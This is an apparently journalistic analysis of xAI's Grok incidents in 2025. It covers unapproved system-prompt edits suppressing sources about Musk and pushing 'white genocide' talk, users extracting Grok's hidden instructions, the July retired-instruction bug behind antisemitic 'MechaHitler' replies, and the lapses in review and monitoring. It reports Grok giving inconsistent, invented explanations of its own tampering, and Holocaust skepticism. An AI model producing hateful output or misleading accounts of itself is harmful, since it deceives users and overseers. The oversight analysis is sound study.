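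One of xAI's listed exclusions could still block reports of leaked keys, because it puts vulnerabilities reported by automated tools out of scope if nobody has validated them. This is a sensible way to filter out junk, but GitGuardian's March 2 alert was an automated report of this kind. Under a strict reading, someone would have had to try the key on xAI's servers before the company would accept the report.

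## The February and May 2025 prompt changes that xAI blamed on employees

In February and again in May 2025, someone added an instruction on a politically sensitive subject to Grok's system prompt. xAI later said it had not approved either change. Changing what Grok told other people required access to the system prompt, which xAI's staff had. Neither leaked key is known to have let anyone do this.

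### February: an order to ignore certain sources

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and within days users were sharing answers that embarrassed the company. When they asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, the chatbot named Trump, and in some versions Musk as well. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI's quick fix was an extra line in the prompt that kept Grok from commenting on death penalty cases. Grok also named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X.

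On Sunday, February 23, users reported a new instruction. One of them had asked Grok to print out everything it was told to do when answering a question about the biggest disinformation spreader on X. The list, as eWeek describes it, included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The order also turned up in the reasoning that Grok 3 can display before it answers, according to a Business Insider report quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). It worked only in part, since Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title. (Some summaries date the episode to 2024, but xAI did not release Grok 3 until 2025.)

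xAI confirmed the printout almost immediately. Without that confirmation it would have been weak evidence, because chatbots can invent such lists. Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who ran the company's engineering, wrote on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that xAI had removed it as soon as users pointed it out. He said the employee had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help". In a separate post, he said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, also quotes his denial that Musk was involved "at any point".

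The motive he described is believable. xAI had just used an approved prompt line to suppress an embarrassing answer about Trump and Musk, and a new employee might well have thought adding another was routine.

Babuschkin's verdict on the process is harder to accept. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread* quotes a post in which he wrote that "the system is working as it should", because xAI leaves its prompts unprotected and users had been able to see the problem. Openness did help, but users found the instruction only after it had gone live, and only by questioning the chatbot. The Decoder pointed out that the same prompt told Grok never to display its instructions. Babuschkin replied that this was meant to keep the text from slipping into answers by accident. That purpose is reasonable, but the rule also made the prompt harder to inspect.

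Removing the line did not permanently restore the old answers. When The Decoder repeated the question in April, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 answered that the biggest spreader was difficult to identify. The site took this consistency as a sign of deliberate adjustment. A routine model update could also explain it, and xAI has not said which was the cause.

### May 14: off-topic replies about South Africa

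xAI later said that someone changed the prompt of the @grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The bot soon began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that the country's white farmers are victims of an organized campaign of killing. South African courts and many journalists have disputed that claim.

A baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of the Baltimore Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Grok gave a figure, then discussed farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", an old anti-apartheid song. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* quotes the reply in full and reports that Grok also discussed the subject in the voice of the *Star Wars* character Jar Jar Binks. Other users got similar replies to questions about HBO's name, a wrestling match and a video of a kitten. Grok did not always endorse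 the claim of white genocide, and it ended the Henderson reply by noting that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide.

Outsiders confirmed the pattern while it was happening. CNBC reproduced the replies using several accounts, according to its story on NBC DFW, *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed’* (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tagged the bot under a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and received the same talking points. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, with documenting the behavior first.

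404 Media reported that the bot was still posting these replies in the afternoon. The edit had been live for nearly six hours by noon Eastern time, and for longer if 404 Media meant a time zone farther west. The replies stopped later that day. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that somebody then deleted many of them. As a result, nobody outside the company can now count the affected users or calculate what share of replies went wrong.

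xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Its explanation appeared on X late on Thursday, May 15, by which time it was already Friday in Europe, and some accounts give the later date. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) went online at 9:50 p.m. Pacific, which puts the statement less than 43 hours after the edit.

### xAI's explanation and its three promises

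xAI wrote that the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", and that this violated its internal policies and core values. It said that it had conducted a thorough investigation. It also wrote that its existing code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". The full text, which VentureBeat reproduced, contains three promises:

- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change and comment on it.
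- It would add checks "to ensure that xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review".
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems had missed.

xAI never actually said in this statement that an employee had made the change. Its wording was that "an unauthorized modification was made". The Associated Press story exists in at least two versions that handle this differently. In the one that Newsday (2025) ran, an xAI employee made the change, while WAVY, a Virginia television station, has "someone" doing so and adds that the company didn't say who. The phrase "rogue employee", which soon spread through the coverage, came from a reply that Grok generated under xAI's post, as WSVN, a Miami station, reported. It was still natural to conclude that an employee was responsible, given what xAI promised to stop employees from doing.

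Platformer welcomed xAI's publication of its prompts, provided the company kept it up. DiResta (2025), in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, argued that developers should also disclose when they adjust a model by hand in response to the news or an executive's decision, and keep audit trails for its outputs. DiResta, who studies propaganda, thought publication might turn out to be "transparency theater". Publishing a copy of the prompt could not by itself have prevented the May edit to the live version.

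### The replies about the Holocaust

On May 15, the day after the edit, the bot questioned how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. It attributed the figure of six million to "mainstream sources" and said, "I'm skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" (Musk Watch, 2025). It added that numbers can be manipulated for political narratives. In the same reply, it condemned the genocide and called its scale undeniable. The primary evidence is extensive, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum lists the claim that six million is an exaggeration among common distortions of the Holocaust.

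Most news stories carried an explanation generated by Grok itself. When a user asked the next day about its skepticism, Grok blamed the unauthorized change of May 14 and said the problem had been corrected by May 15. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) reproduces that answer. Futurism collected other Grok answers that contradict it, including one that described the original reply as "nuanced, not skeptical". Some retellings attribute the explanation to xAI, but The Decoder noted on May 19 that the company had not clarified whether the unauthorized change and the original reply were connected.

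The May edit may also have affected Grok's answers about history outside South Africa. The timing fits, and an instruction to doubt mainstream accounts of South Africa could have had that effect. However, the only evidence that the edit contained such an instruction is a text that Grok itself produced.

The prompt that xAI published that Thursday as Grok's proper instructions contains another possible cause. According to Newsday, it told the bot that it was "extremely skeptical" and did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". That wording could easily lead a model to doubt a death toll that it associates with mainstream sources. If that happened, xAI had presumably approved the sentence responsible, and stricter control over who edits the prompt would not have helped. The Decoder found that by May 21 Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.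 This doesn't show which cause was responsible, since xAI could have fixed either by then.

### The two accounts compared

| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Answers affected | Grok 3's answers about misinformation | The @grok bot's replies on almost any subject |
| New instruction | Ignore sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | Give "a specific response on a political topic"; xAI has not published the wording |
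| How people noticed | Users got Grok to display the instruction | Users and reporters saw the replies |
| Who spoke for xAI | Igor Babuschkin, in posts on X | The company's official account |
| Whom xAI held responsible | An unnamed employee who had worked at OpenAI | Nobody, though it implied an employee |
| What xAI said about review | Reviewers missed the change | Somebody circumvented the process |
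| Musk's role | Babuschkin denied any | Not mentioned |
| New safeguards | None reported | Published prompts, extra checks, constant monitoring |

Babuschkin said that reviewers had missed the employee's change, according to eWeek and The Decoder. The Decoder adds that it went live with a larger update. Taken alone, his remark that the employee had acted "without asking anyone" suggests that one person at xAI could change the live prompt unaided. The Volokh Conspiracy also quotes him wishing that the employee had talked to him first, so he seems to have been relying on people to ask.

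These statements are compatible. An employee can submit a change without discussing whether it is a good idea, and a reviewer reading a long update can approve it without noticing one bad line. If that happened, xAI did have a review process in February, but the reviewer missed the line.

The May failure was different because, according to xAI, somebody got around the review process, so presumably no reviewer saw the change. By promising to make sure that employees "can't" edit the prompt without review, xAI also effectively admitted that at least one of them could until then. The February incident had shown 80 days earlier that a single unapproved line could reach users and make international news. Babuschkin described no new safeguard at that time, at least in the posts that reporters quoted, and if xAI added one without announcing it, it did not stop the May edit.

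### What would have stopped each edit

Employees can easily skip a review rule that software doesn't enforce, and technical barriers often cover less than companies think. Engineers may review a prompt in a repository while the live service reads a separate copy from a settings page or database. If employees can edit that copy directly, they can bypass the review. The usual remedy is to let only an automated release system change the live copy, and to have that system accept only text that a second person has approved.

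That arrangement separates duties so that no one person can write a change, approve it and put it live. In May, whoever made the edit would have needed a second person to approve it. In February, according to Babuschkin, a reviewer missed the line in the update, so xAI would also have needed to make prompt changes easier to notice. It could have required engineers to submit them separately from other code, and sent any line naming a politician or the company's owner to a senior reviewer.

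Requiring one engineer to write a prompt change and another to approve it offers less protection when an executive orders the change, because both will probably comply. The process would at least leave a record with both names on it, and two people who could later describe what happened.

Emergency access for repairs is safer if the system logs each use. The engineer requests temporary rights and gives a reason, and the system immediately alerts colleagues. An edit at 3:15 a.m. could be legitimate under this scheme, but a second person would have known about it within minutes. The engineer making the change must not be able to alter the log.

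Staged release, which gives a new prompt to a small share of users first, would have worked very well in May. If only one reply in ten had gone off topic to discuss South Africa, someone reading 50 random replies would have had a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one. Even an automatic check for whether replies mentioned the subject of the question would probably have flagged the problem.

The February line would have been far harder to catch by random sampling. If one question in 10,000 concerned Musk and misinformation, a random sample of 500 would have had about a 5% chance of including one. Even then, the answer might have looked normal, because a reader can't see which sources a chatbot has ignored. To detect this kind of slant, xAI would have needed to run a fixed set of sensitive questions before and after every change to the prompt.

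The monitoring team that xAI promised has the same strengths and weaknesses. Staff watching Grok on the morning of May 14 could have stopped the flood of replies within minutes. They would probably have missed February's instruction, which was discovered only because users were testing what Grok would say about its owner.

These controls would have delayed both edits, but neither was an urgent fix for a broken service, and an hour's wait would not have harmed users.

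### Who was responsible?

Commentators have attributed the May edit to an employee acting alone, an order from an executive, or a careless mistake. These explanations overlap, because a change that an employee or executive wanted could also have been badly written.

There is good evidence of carelessness. Golbeck told the Associated Press that the replies made nearly identical points whatever the question, which suggested that someone had hard-coded an answer and "made a mistake so it was coming up a lot more often" than intended. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, said in 404 Media that a subtler method, such as adjusting the model's weights, would have affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt, and said that if it was the cause, xAI had deployed it without enough testing. All three were judging from the bot's behavior,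 before xAI confirmed that someone had changed the prompt.

The most likely mistake is that someone who wanted Grok to answer questions about South Africa in a certain way failed to limit the instruction to those questions. The political content is very unlikely to have been an accident, since xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response.

The main evidence that a lone employee made the May change is xAI's own account. Only xAI could see its records, and it said that the change broke its rules and bypassed its review. The February change is a precedent, with a fairly detailed account of who made it and why. But xAI had an obvious interest in this explanation and published nothing to support it. The employee's motive is also unclear. VentureBeat thought the edit might have been a political stunt, a statement by someone disgruntled or an experiment that went wrong. The wording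 of the edit is consistent with wanting either to please Musk or to humiliate him.

The suspicion that Musk ordered the May change is based on his apparent motive and the change's similarity to the one in February. Musk grew up in South Africa and has accused some of its politicians of promoting white genocide. The topic was in the news because the Trump administration had admitted 59 white South Africans as refugees a few days earlier. According to Musk Watch, Musk had called Grok "embarrassing" the week before, after it contradicted right-wing attacks on George Soros and Bill Gates. Grok had also been describing white genocide as a debunked theory, and some of those posts later disappeared from X. The February instruction had protected Musk personally, so both unapproved changes pushed Grok toward something he would have liked.

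It is reasonable to ask whether Musk or another manager was behind the edits, but no published document or named witness connects any of them to either one. The posts may have disappeared because a clumsy cleanup removed everything that mentioned the phrase. An employee could also have guessed what Musk wanted and acted without an order, which would have left the same pattern.

When Riedl told 404 Media that he "wouldn't put it past certain individuals" to demand that a chatbot share their obsession, he was discussing the possibility that xAI had amplified a concept inside the model. Anthropic did this in 2024 to make a version of its Claude model talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. Such amplification takes specialist work and could not happen by accident, so it would have pointed to a deliberate project. That argument became much weaker once xAI said the cause was a prompt change,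 which anyone with access could have typed.

Babuschkin's denial covers only the February change. xAI's May statement did not mention Musk, and neither Platformer nor DiResta had found any comment from him on the incident when they published. Accounts of the July failure mention Musk editing Grok's prompts himself, which makes an order from above in May easier to imagine but does not show that there was one.

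Grok's statements are not evidence for any of these explanations, because a language model has no memory of who edited its prompt. It produces a plausible answer from the text it is given, which on X can include the latest rumors. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* describes a conversation in which Grok cited users' posts and press reports as proof that someone had tampered with it. On Wednesday Grok told CNBC that it appeared to have been instructed to address white genocide, but by Thursday morning it was denying that it had been programmed to promote harmful ideologies. It told a *Rolling Stone* writer that Musk was probably not responsible, since he runs the company and wouldn't need to act in secret.

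The same caution applies to the supposed text of the May instruction. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce a "verbatim" prompt instructing it to accept white genocide as real. The prompt might be genuine, since users had extracted the real February instruction by similar means. But unlike in February, xAI did not confirm the wording, only that there had been an instruction on a political topic.

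### What xAI never disclosed

xAI has not named the person behind either edit. For May it has not even given the person's job or said whether one person or several took part. It has published none of the findings of its investigation, so it is not known whether anybody asked for the change. The company was able to date the edit to within a few minutes, which suggests that it had a log and could probably see which account had made it.

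It is equally unclear how the review process was "circumvented." Someone could have edited the live prompt directly, used emergency access, switched off a check or had a friend approve the change without reading it. Each would need a different fix, so outsiders can't judge whether the "additional checks and measures" were the right ones without knowing what happened. xAI did not describe those measures either. It also did not say who noticed the problem internally, when the old prompt was restored, or who deleted the replies.

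The consequences for those involved are also unknown. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what happened to the staff who rolled out the May change. In February, Babuschkin had written that "people make mistakes" and that the company loved everyone on the team. That sounds as if the employee kept the job, but he did not say so.

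A lawsuit might eventually reveal more about the prompt changes. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing the company in California. Kim alleges that xAI failed to prioritize safety while developing Grok and fired him in September 2025, ahead of a presentation on the subject to its leadership. The reported claims concern safety in general and don't mention the prompt changes, but Kim was complaining to supervisors in 2025, the year the changes were made, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records.

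## The July 2025 update that brought back old instructions

xAI blamed code for Grok's behavior in July 2025, after blaming people for its behavior in February and May. Late on July 7, an update to the software that prepares text for the @grok bot switched on a set of instructions that the company had retired. By the next afternoon, the bot had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game villain, and xAI had taken it offline. The company has not said that anyone got around its review process, so a stricter review rule might not have helped.

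### Sixteen hours

According to xAI's apology on the Grok account (2025), the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8, began to investigate, and disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 p.m. The apology appeared on July 12, Eastern time. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) dates it to late Friday night, when it was still July 11 in California.

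Members of both houses of Congress wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (U.S. Senate, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). Jewish Insider reported that it had also suggested ways to break into an X user's house and assault him.

xAI's figure of 16 hours runs from the release to the shutdown, so the faulty version was live the whole time. For at least three of those hours, staff already knew something was wrong. They didn't need to find the cause before acting, because going back to the previous day's version of the code would have removed the old instructions. xAI has not explained why it didn't do that. It also hasn't said whether the round-the-clock monitors it promised in May were on duty that night.

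### Eleven retired instructions

xAI located the fault "upstream" of the bot, meaning in code that runs before the model receives its text. After the update, this code added eleven instructions to the ones the bot was supposed to get. Most look harmless. They told the bot to answer in the language of the post, for example, or to make clear when it was guessing. Another called the bot "extremely skeptical" and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. xAI had published that wording in May as part of Grok's proper instructions, so at least some of the retired set had been in official use less than two months earlier.

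To find the culprits, xAI ran what engineers call ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what changes. In the simplest version, an engineer runs the bot on some of the threads that went wrong, with all eleven lines in place, then takes out one line, runs the same threads again and compares the replies. xAI said its experiments pointed to three lines:

- The bot was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
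- It should understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and not repeat information already in the post.

The method is sound, but xAI published no replies or counts and did not say how many threads it used, so outsiders can't check the result. Removing lines one at a time can show that a line was necessary for the bad replies, given the rest of the prompt, but not that the line would have been enough by itself.

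### Why a line about tone can win

The model receives its instructions, the thread and the user's question as one long text, and the instruction to reflect the tone of a post lets whoever wrote the post decide part of how the bot behaves. This does no harm when the post is a football story, but when it is a racist joke, following the instruction means replying with another racist joke.

The bot's own replies then become part of the thread. If it answers a hostile post in kind, the next person who tags it gives it two hostile posts to match, one of them its own. xAI said the lines had reinforced leanings users had triggered earlier in a thread, including hate speech. The ban on repeating information may have made this worse, because a bot that has to match an extremist post without restating it must add something new.

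It can also be hard to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 openly available models, none of them Grok, instructions that could not all be followed, such as different ways of capitalizing the same names. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. When they were in separate messages, the result varied by model family. The Qwen models usually disregarded a policy in the system message when a later instruction contradicted it, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy. At most 3% of replies mentioned the conflict, by a keyword count.

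On that evidence, if lines added to the end of Grok's prompt directly contradicted earlier ones, Grok might well follow the earlier ones. The tone instruction could take effect without overriding the instruction to be truthful, because it doesn't openly contradict it. It only gives more weight to the thread, which comes later and is written by strangers.

Grok copied its users at other times too. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.1 million posts from threads involving the bot between March and October 2025. Software flagged 366 of its replies, or 0.09%, as toxic. The researchers read these and found that the bot had often been asked to play a character or had picked up a hostile user's language. The true rate was probably higher, because X may have deleted the worst replies before the researchers could collect them. A year after the incident, *Auditing Political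 Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested several chatbots by asking about gun control after a conversation on abortion. Only Grok's answers on guns mirrored the political identity the user had shown on abortion.

### The line xAI added on purpose

A rival explanation is a change that xAI deliberately made to Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend, after Musk had spent weeks accusing the bot of "parroting legacy media". The new instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated.

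The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that this line was in place by July 6, about two days before the worst replies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, dates the change to Monday, July 7. On either date, xAI made the change before the faulty update.

The new line is easy to confuse with the retired one about offending people who are politically correct. xAI wrote and published the new line on purpose. The retired line was never in the published prompt and, according to the company, came back by accident.

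xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on July 8, which some users took as an admission. The apology four days later didn't mention it. It soon returned. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found a version in the prompt that xAI published after the apology, now asking for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

### Reasons to doubt each account

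Many of the experts quoted on the incident spoke before xAI had explained it, so they were judging the published line. Solomon Messing of New York University told Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, was sure that the same sentence would not have had a similar effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. But Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, said in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) that one sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

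xAI's own account has some support. Users who opened the private version of Grok did not report the same behavior, as thezvi noted, which fits a fault in the bot's software better than a fault in a model that both versions shared. In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told House members that the cause was "a bug, plain and simple". Lim said that the incident had involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

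The apology said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Musk was less definite. In a post the same day, July 12, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). Both can be partly right, since a prompt can only bring out what a model has learned to produce. But if the model needed very little prompting, deleting eleven lines would have fixed only part of the problem.

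One of the best-known replies also doesn't fit well with the idea that the bot only echoed extremists. A user asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot. Grok named a "Cindy Steinberg", who had supposedly celebrated the deaths of children in a Texas flood, and added, "that surname? Every damn time". The post came from a troll account and was vicious, but it wasn't antisemitic. An instruction to match the tone could explain an angry reply, but the antisemitic meme had to come from somewhere else, perhaps from other posts in the thread or from the model's training. A screenshot of an exchange with Grok may also leave out part of what the bot read, because users can hide instructions in their posts.

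Some critics suspected that the bot was running a different model. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* describes a theory from Wyatt Walls, who tests chatbots, that xAI might have quietly put Grok 4 on X before its July 9 launch. The evidence was that both the bot and Grok 4 seemed to identify with Musk. The bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk. This evidence is suggestive at best, and the theory conflicts with Lim's account only if the model changed at the same time as the code.

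### Could both have contributed?

The two explanations are compatible. Comparing periods with and without each set of lines gives a rough test:

| | Without the "politically incorrect" line | With it |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the retired lines** | June 2025: Musk complains that Grok repeats the mainstream media | July 6 to 7: users complain of a shift to the right |
| **With the retired lines** | Some earlier period, with no known outburst on this scale | July 7 to 8: praise for Hitler |

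xAI called the old instructions "deprecated", which implies that the bot once ran on them. If it did so without praising Hitler, something else must have been different in July. The "politically incorrect" line is an obvious candidate. So is the removal of lines telling the bot to be cautious about posts on X and web search results, which Walls pointed out was part of the same edit. A bot that relies more on posts and also has to match their tone would be unusually easy to push into harmful replies.

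The published line alone seems to have had a milder effect. The New York Times ran old versions of the prompt through xAI's API with 41 political questions, and by July 11 the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of them. This is good evidence that prompts can shift the political slant of Grok's answers, though the Times did not recreate the hostile threads of July 8. The line was also in the deployed Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), and no outburst on the scale of July 8 is known to have followed. That prompt also included an instruction to reject any inappropriate earlier replies by Grok that the model found.

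Most likely, then, the retired lines set off the worst replies and the deliberate changes made them more extreme. This is not certain, because the model was also changing and many more people tried to provoke the bot once screenshots spread. xAI could settle the matter by running the same threads through the same model with all four combinations in the table. In the ablations it described, it looked for the cause only among the retired lines.

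### Who approves the owner's changes?

In the same July 12 post, Musk wrote that he had spent "several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt". He didn't say that he had changed the live version himself, and he may have been testing wording privately or working with engineers. Still, the head of the company was personally working on the text that xAI had promised in May to protect with extra checks.

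Musk had made a similar public promise about one of Grok's answers. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it replied "misinformation and disinformation", and he said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was "low fertility rates", a favorite theme of his, according to WBUR (2025).

An owner can legitimately decide what a product should say, but xAI's May promise covered "employees", and the company has not said whether Musk's changes need anyone else's approval. A group of House Democrats asked whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the version of Grok for the Pentagon. If he can approve his own changes, he is authorized to make the same untested edit that would be unauthorized if an engineer made it.

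A sensible rule would let Musk set the goal but require the wording to go through the same tests and a second reviewer. Even a reviewer who wouldn't refuse him over politics could point out that a sentence made the bot insult people.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

Within days of its launch, Grok 4 was also often searching for Musk's views before answering questions about controversial subjects. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this with the question "Should we colonize Mars?" No one found an instruction telling the model to do this.

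On July 15, xAI said that when a user asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to the company, the model then looked for statements by xAI or Musk so that it could agree with them, because xAI had built it. xAI added an instruction to the prompt that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

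xAI treated this as a temporary measure. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes the company's note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The tendency came from how the model reasoned, so another question might still trigger it in a form the new sentence didn't cover.

At the same time, xAI stopped Grok 4 from giving its surname as Hitler, an answer that came from the viral "MechaHitler" meme. The July 8 failure was still affecting a newer model a week later because the resulting posts and jokes remained online after xAI removed the old instructions.

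### Testing what reviewers can't see

In its apology, xAI said that it tests a new model by itself, then tests it again once it is connected to the bot. The second round includes attempts to provoke bad behavior and tries the bot's prompt on the range of personalities found on X. But by xAI's account, the July 7 update brought no new model. xAI also said that changes to the bot go through "standard procedures", but it didn't say whether this update went through all of them. The tests may not have run, or they may have used a version of the prompt without the retired lines. If they did use the prompt that went live, they can't have included enough threads like those of July 8.

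A human reviewer could easily have approved the update too. The retired lines were already in xAI's code, so the change that switched them on may not have displayed them. Even a reviewer who saw them might not have worried about an instruction to reply like a human. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and found that being able to read a prompt does not make its effects easy to predict. Developers often have to find out by trial and error, so a reviewer may approve a change without knowing what it will do.

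Regression tests address this problem by rerunning a fixed set of cases after every change to check that whatever worked before still works. The simplest one here would not have needed the model. Software could have assembled the finished prompt for a sample post before and after the update and compared the two, and eleven unexpected lines would have been hard to miss. A second test could have run the bot on a few hundred hostile threads. xAI ran a similar test after the incident, simulating the posts and threads that had caused the trouble to confirm that its repair worked.

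Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from problems that testing misses. If the July update had first gone to 1% of requests, the trope that appeared over 100 times in an hour would have appeared about once. Few people would have seen it, but staff could also easily overlook one reply an hour, so software should monitor the replies to that 1% too.

Messing suggested running a hate-speech detector on the bot's output. The same detector could also trigger an automatic rollback to the previous version, without waiting for a person. At the rate that Migliarini and colleagues measured, 10,000 normal replies would contain about nine toxic ones. If toxic replies occurred independently, roughly one batch in 100,000 would reach a limit of 25 by chance. Toxic replies actually come in clusters, so xAI would need a somewhat higher limit, but an unnecessary rollback does little harm compared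 with a repeat of July 8.

xAI says it has since added pre-release checks and monitoring, but it has not said whether they include staged release or automatic rollback. A hate-speech detector would still miss a quieter political slant, like the one that the "politically incorrect" line produced. To catch that, xAI would have had to decide in advance which answers it was unwilling to publish, since moving Grok's politics was the purpose of the change.

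## What publishing Grok's prompts lets outsiders check

The day after the South Africa edit of May 2025, xAI opened a public GitHub repository called grok-prompts, the first of three safeguards it had promised. Journalists and researchers have learned a lot from it. But the repository holds copies of Grok's system prompts, and xAI decides when to upload them. By mid-August 2026, xAI had not updated it for almost nine months.

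### What the repository contains

The first files covered four products, according to Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025): the chat assistant, the @grok bot, the DeepSearch research feature and Grok Explain, which explains posts on X. By November 2025, xAI had also published prompts for Grok 4, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. xAI had also added the short prefixes it inserts when developers use its models through the API.

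Readers can compare two versions of a prompt without programming skill because GitHub shows each commit on a page with the date, the deleted lines in red and the new lines in green. When xAI adjusted Grok 4 in July 2025, Willison (2025) linked to one commit that added the line about independent analysis and another that changed grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8.j2, the file with the fix for the Hitler surname.

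The dates of the prompt changes let readers match them to changes in Grok's behavior, sometimes while the behavior is still going on. Fortune published Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on the new instructions about biased media at 7:53 a.m. Pacific time on July 8, more than seven hours before xAI took the bot offline.

Outsiders can also test old prompts by giving them to a model through the API. The New York Times did this to test Grok's politics, using questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder, one question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of May 16, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With July's "politically incorrect" line, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents, though its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version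 for businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. This suggests that the slant probably came mostly from the prompt rather than the model's training.

Researchers who study companies without such a repository have to rely on leaks. *AISPA* (2026), a project that audits system prompts from the user's point of view, took its texts from public collections of leaked and volunteered prompts. The researchers compared several collections and found that they mostly agreed. This makes it less likely that the texts were invented, but they could all be out of date.

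### Almost nine months without an update

In autumn 2025, xAI's GitHub page listed September 2 as the date of the last update to grok-prompts. The next known update was on November 18, and it was still the latest in mid-August 2026, when xAI was actively updating other repositories. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks GitHub projects, listed the last commit as "6 months ago" in late May 2026, which is consistent with the November date.

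xAI had also promised that the public could comment on changes. People have certainly tried. Between the autumn of 2025 and August 2026, the number of open issues, GitHub's term for comments and complaints awaiting a resolution, rose from 46 to 66. Proposed edits from outsiders went from 25 to 27. (These figures leave out anything xAI has closed, so they don't show how many comments it dealt with.)

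The newest model the files probably cover is Grok 4.1, whose model card is dated November 17, 2025, one day before the files were last updated. By August 14, 2026, xAI was selling Grok 4.6 and had made it available in GitHub's coding assistant, according to Tech Dev Notes. xAI's developer guide now covers Grok 4.7.

The newer models may still use the November prompt, but that would be surprising. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 ten weeks apart, and Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found new or rewritten passages on child safety, eating disorders and when to ask a user for clarification. Either way, a reader of grok-prompts can't tell whether xAI has left a prompt unchanged or stopped publishing changes to it.

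Even in November 2025, users could not have learned from the repository which version of Grok they were talking to. From November 1 to 14, xAI gave unannounced early builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users on its website, its apps and X. Two people asking Grok the same question during that period might have reached different models, perhaps with different prompts. In blind comparisons during the rollout, people preferred the new model 64.78% of the time. A staged release like this would have limited the damage in May and July, and xAI evidently knows how to do one, at least for models.

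### Is the published prompt the live one?

A published prompt is evidence of what users get only if something links it to the prompt running in production. Without that link, xAI could change the live prompt and publish the change late or never. It could also publish a sentence it has not deployed. Either could happen without bad faith, since an engineer can easily forget to update the public copy during an emergency.

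This was a practical problem in the July failure. One of the lines xAI blamed told the bot not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the repository for that line and found that no version had included it, so someone who had read every commit since May would not have known it existed.

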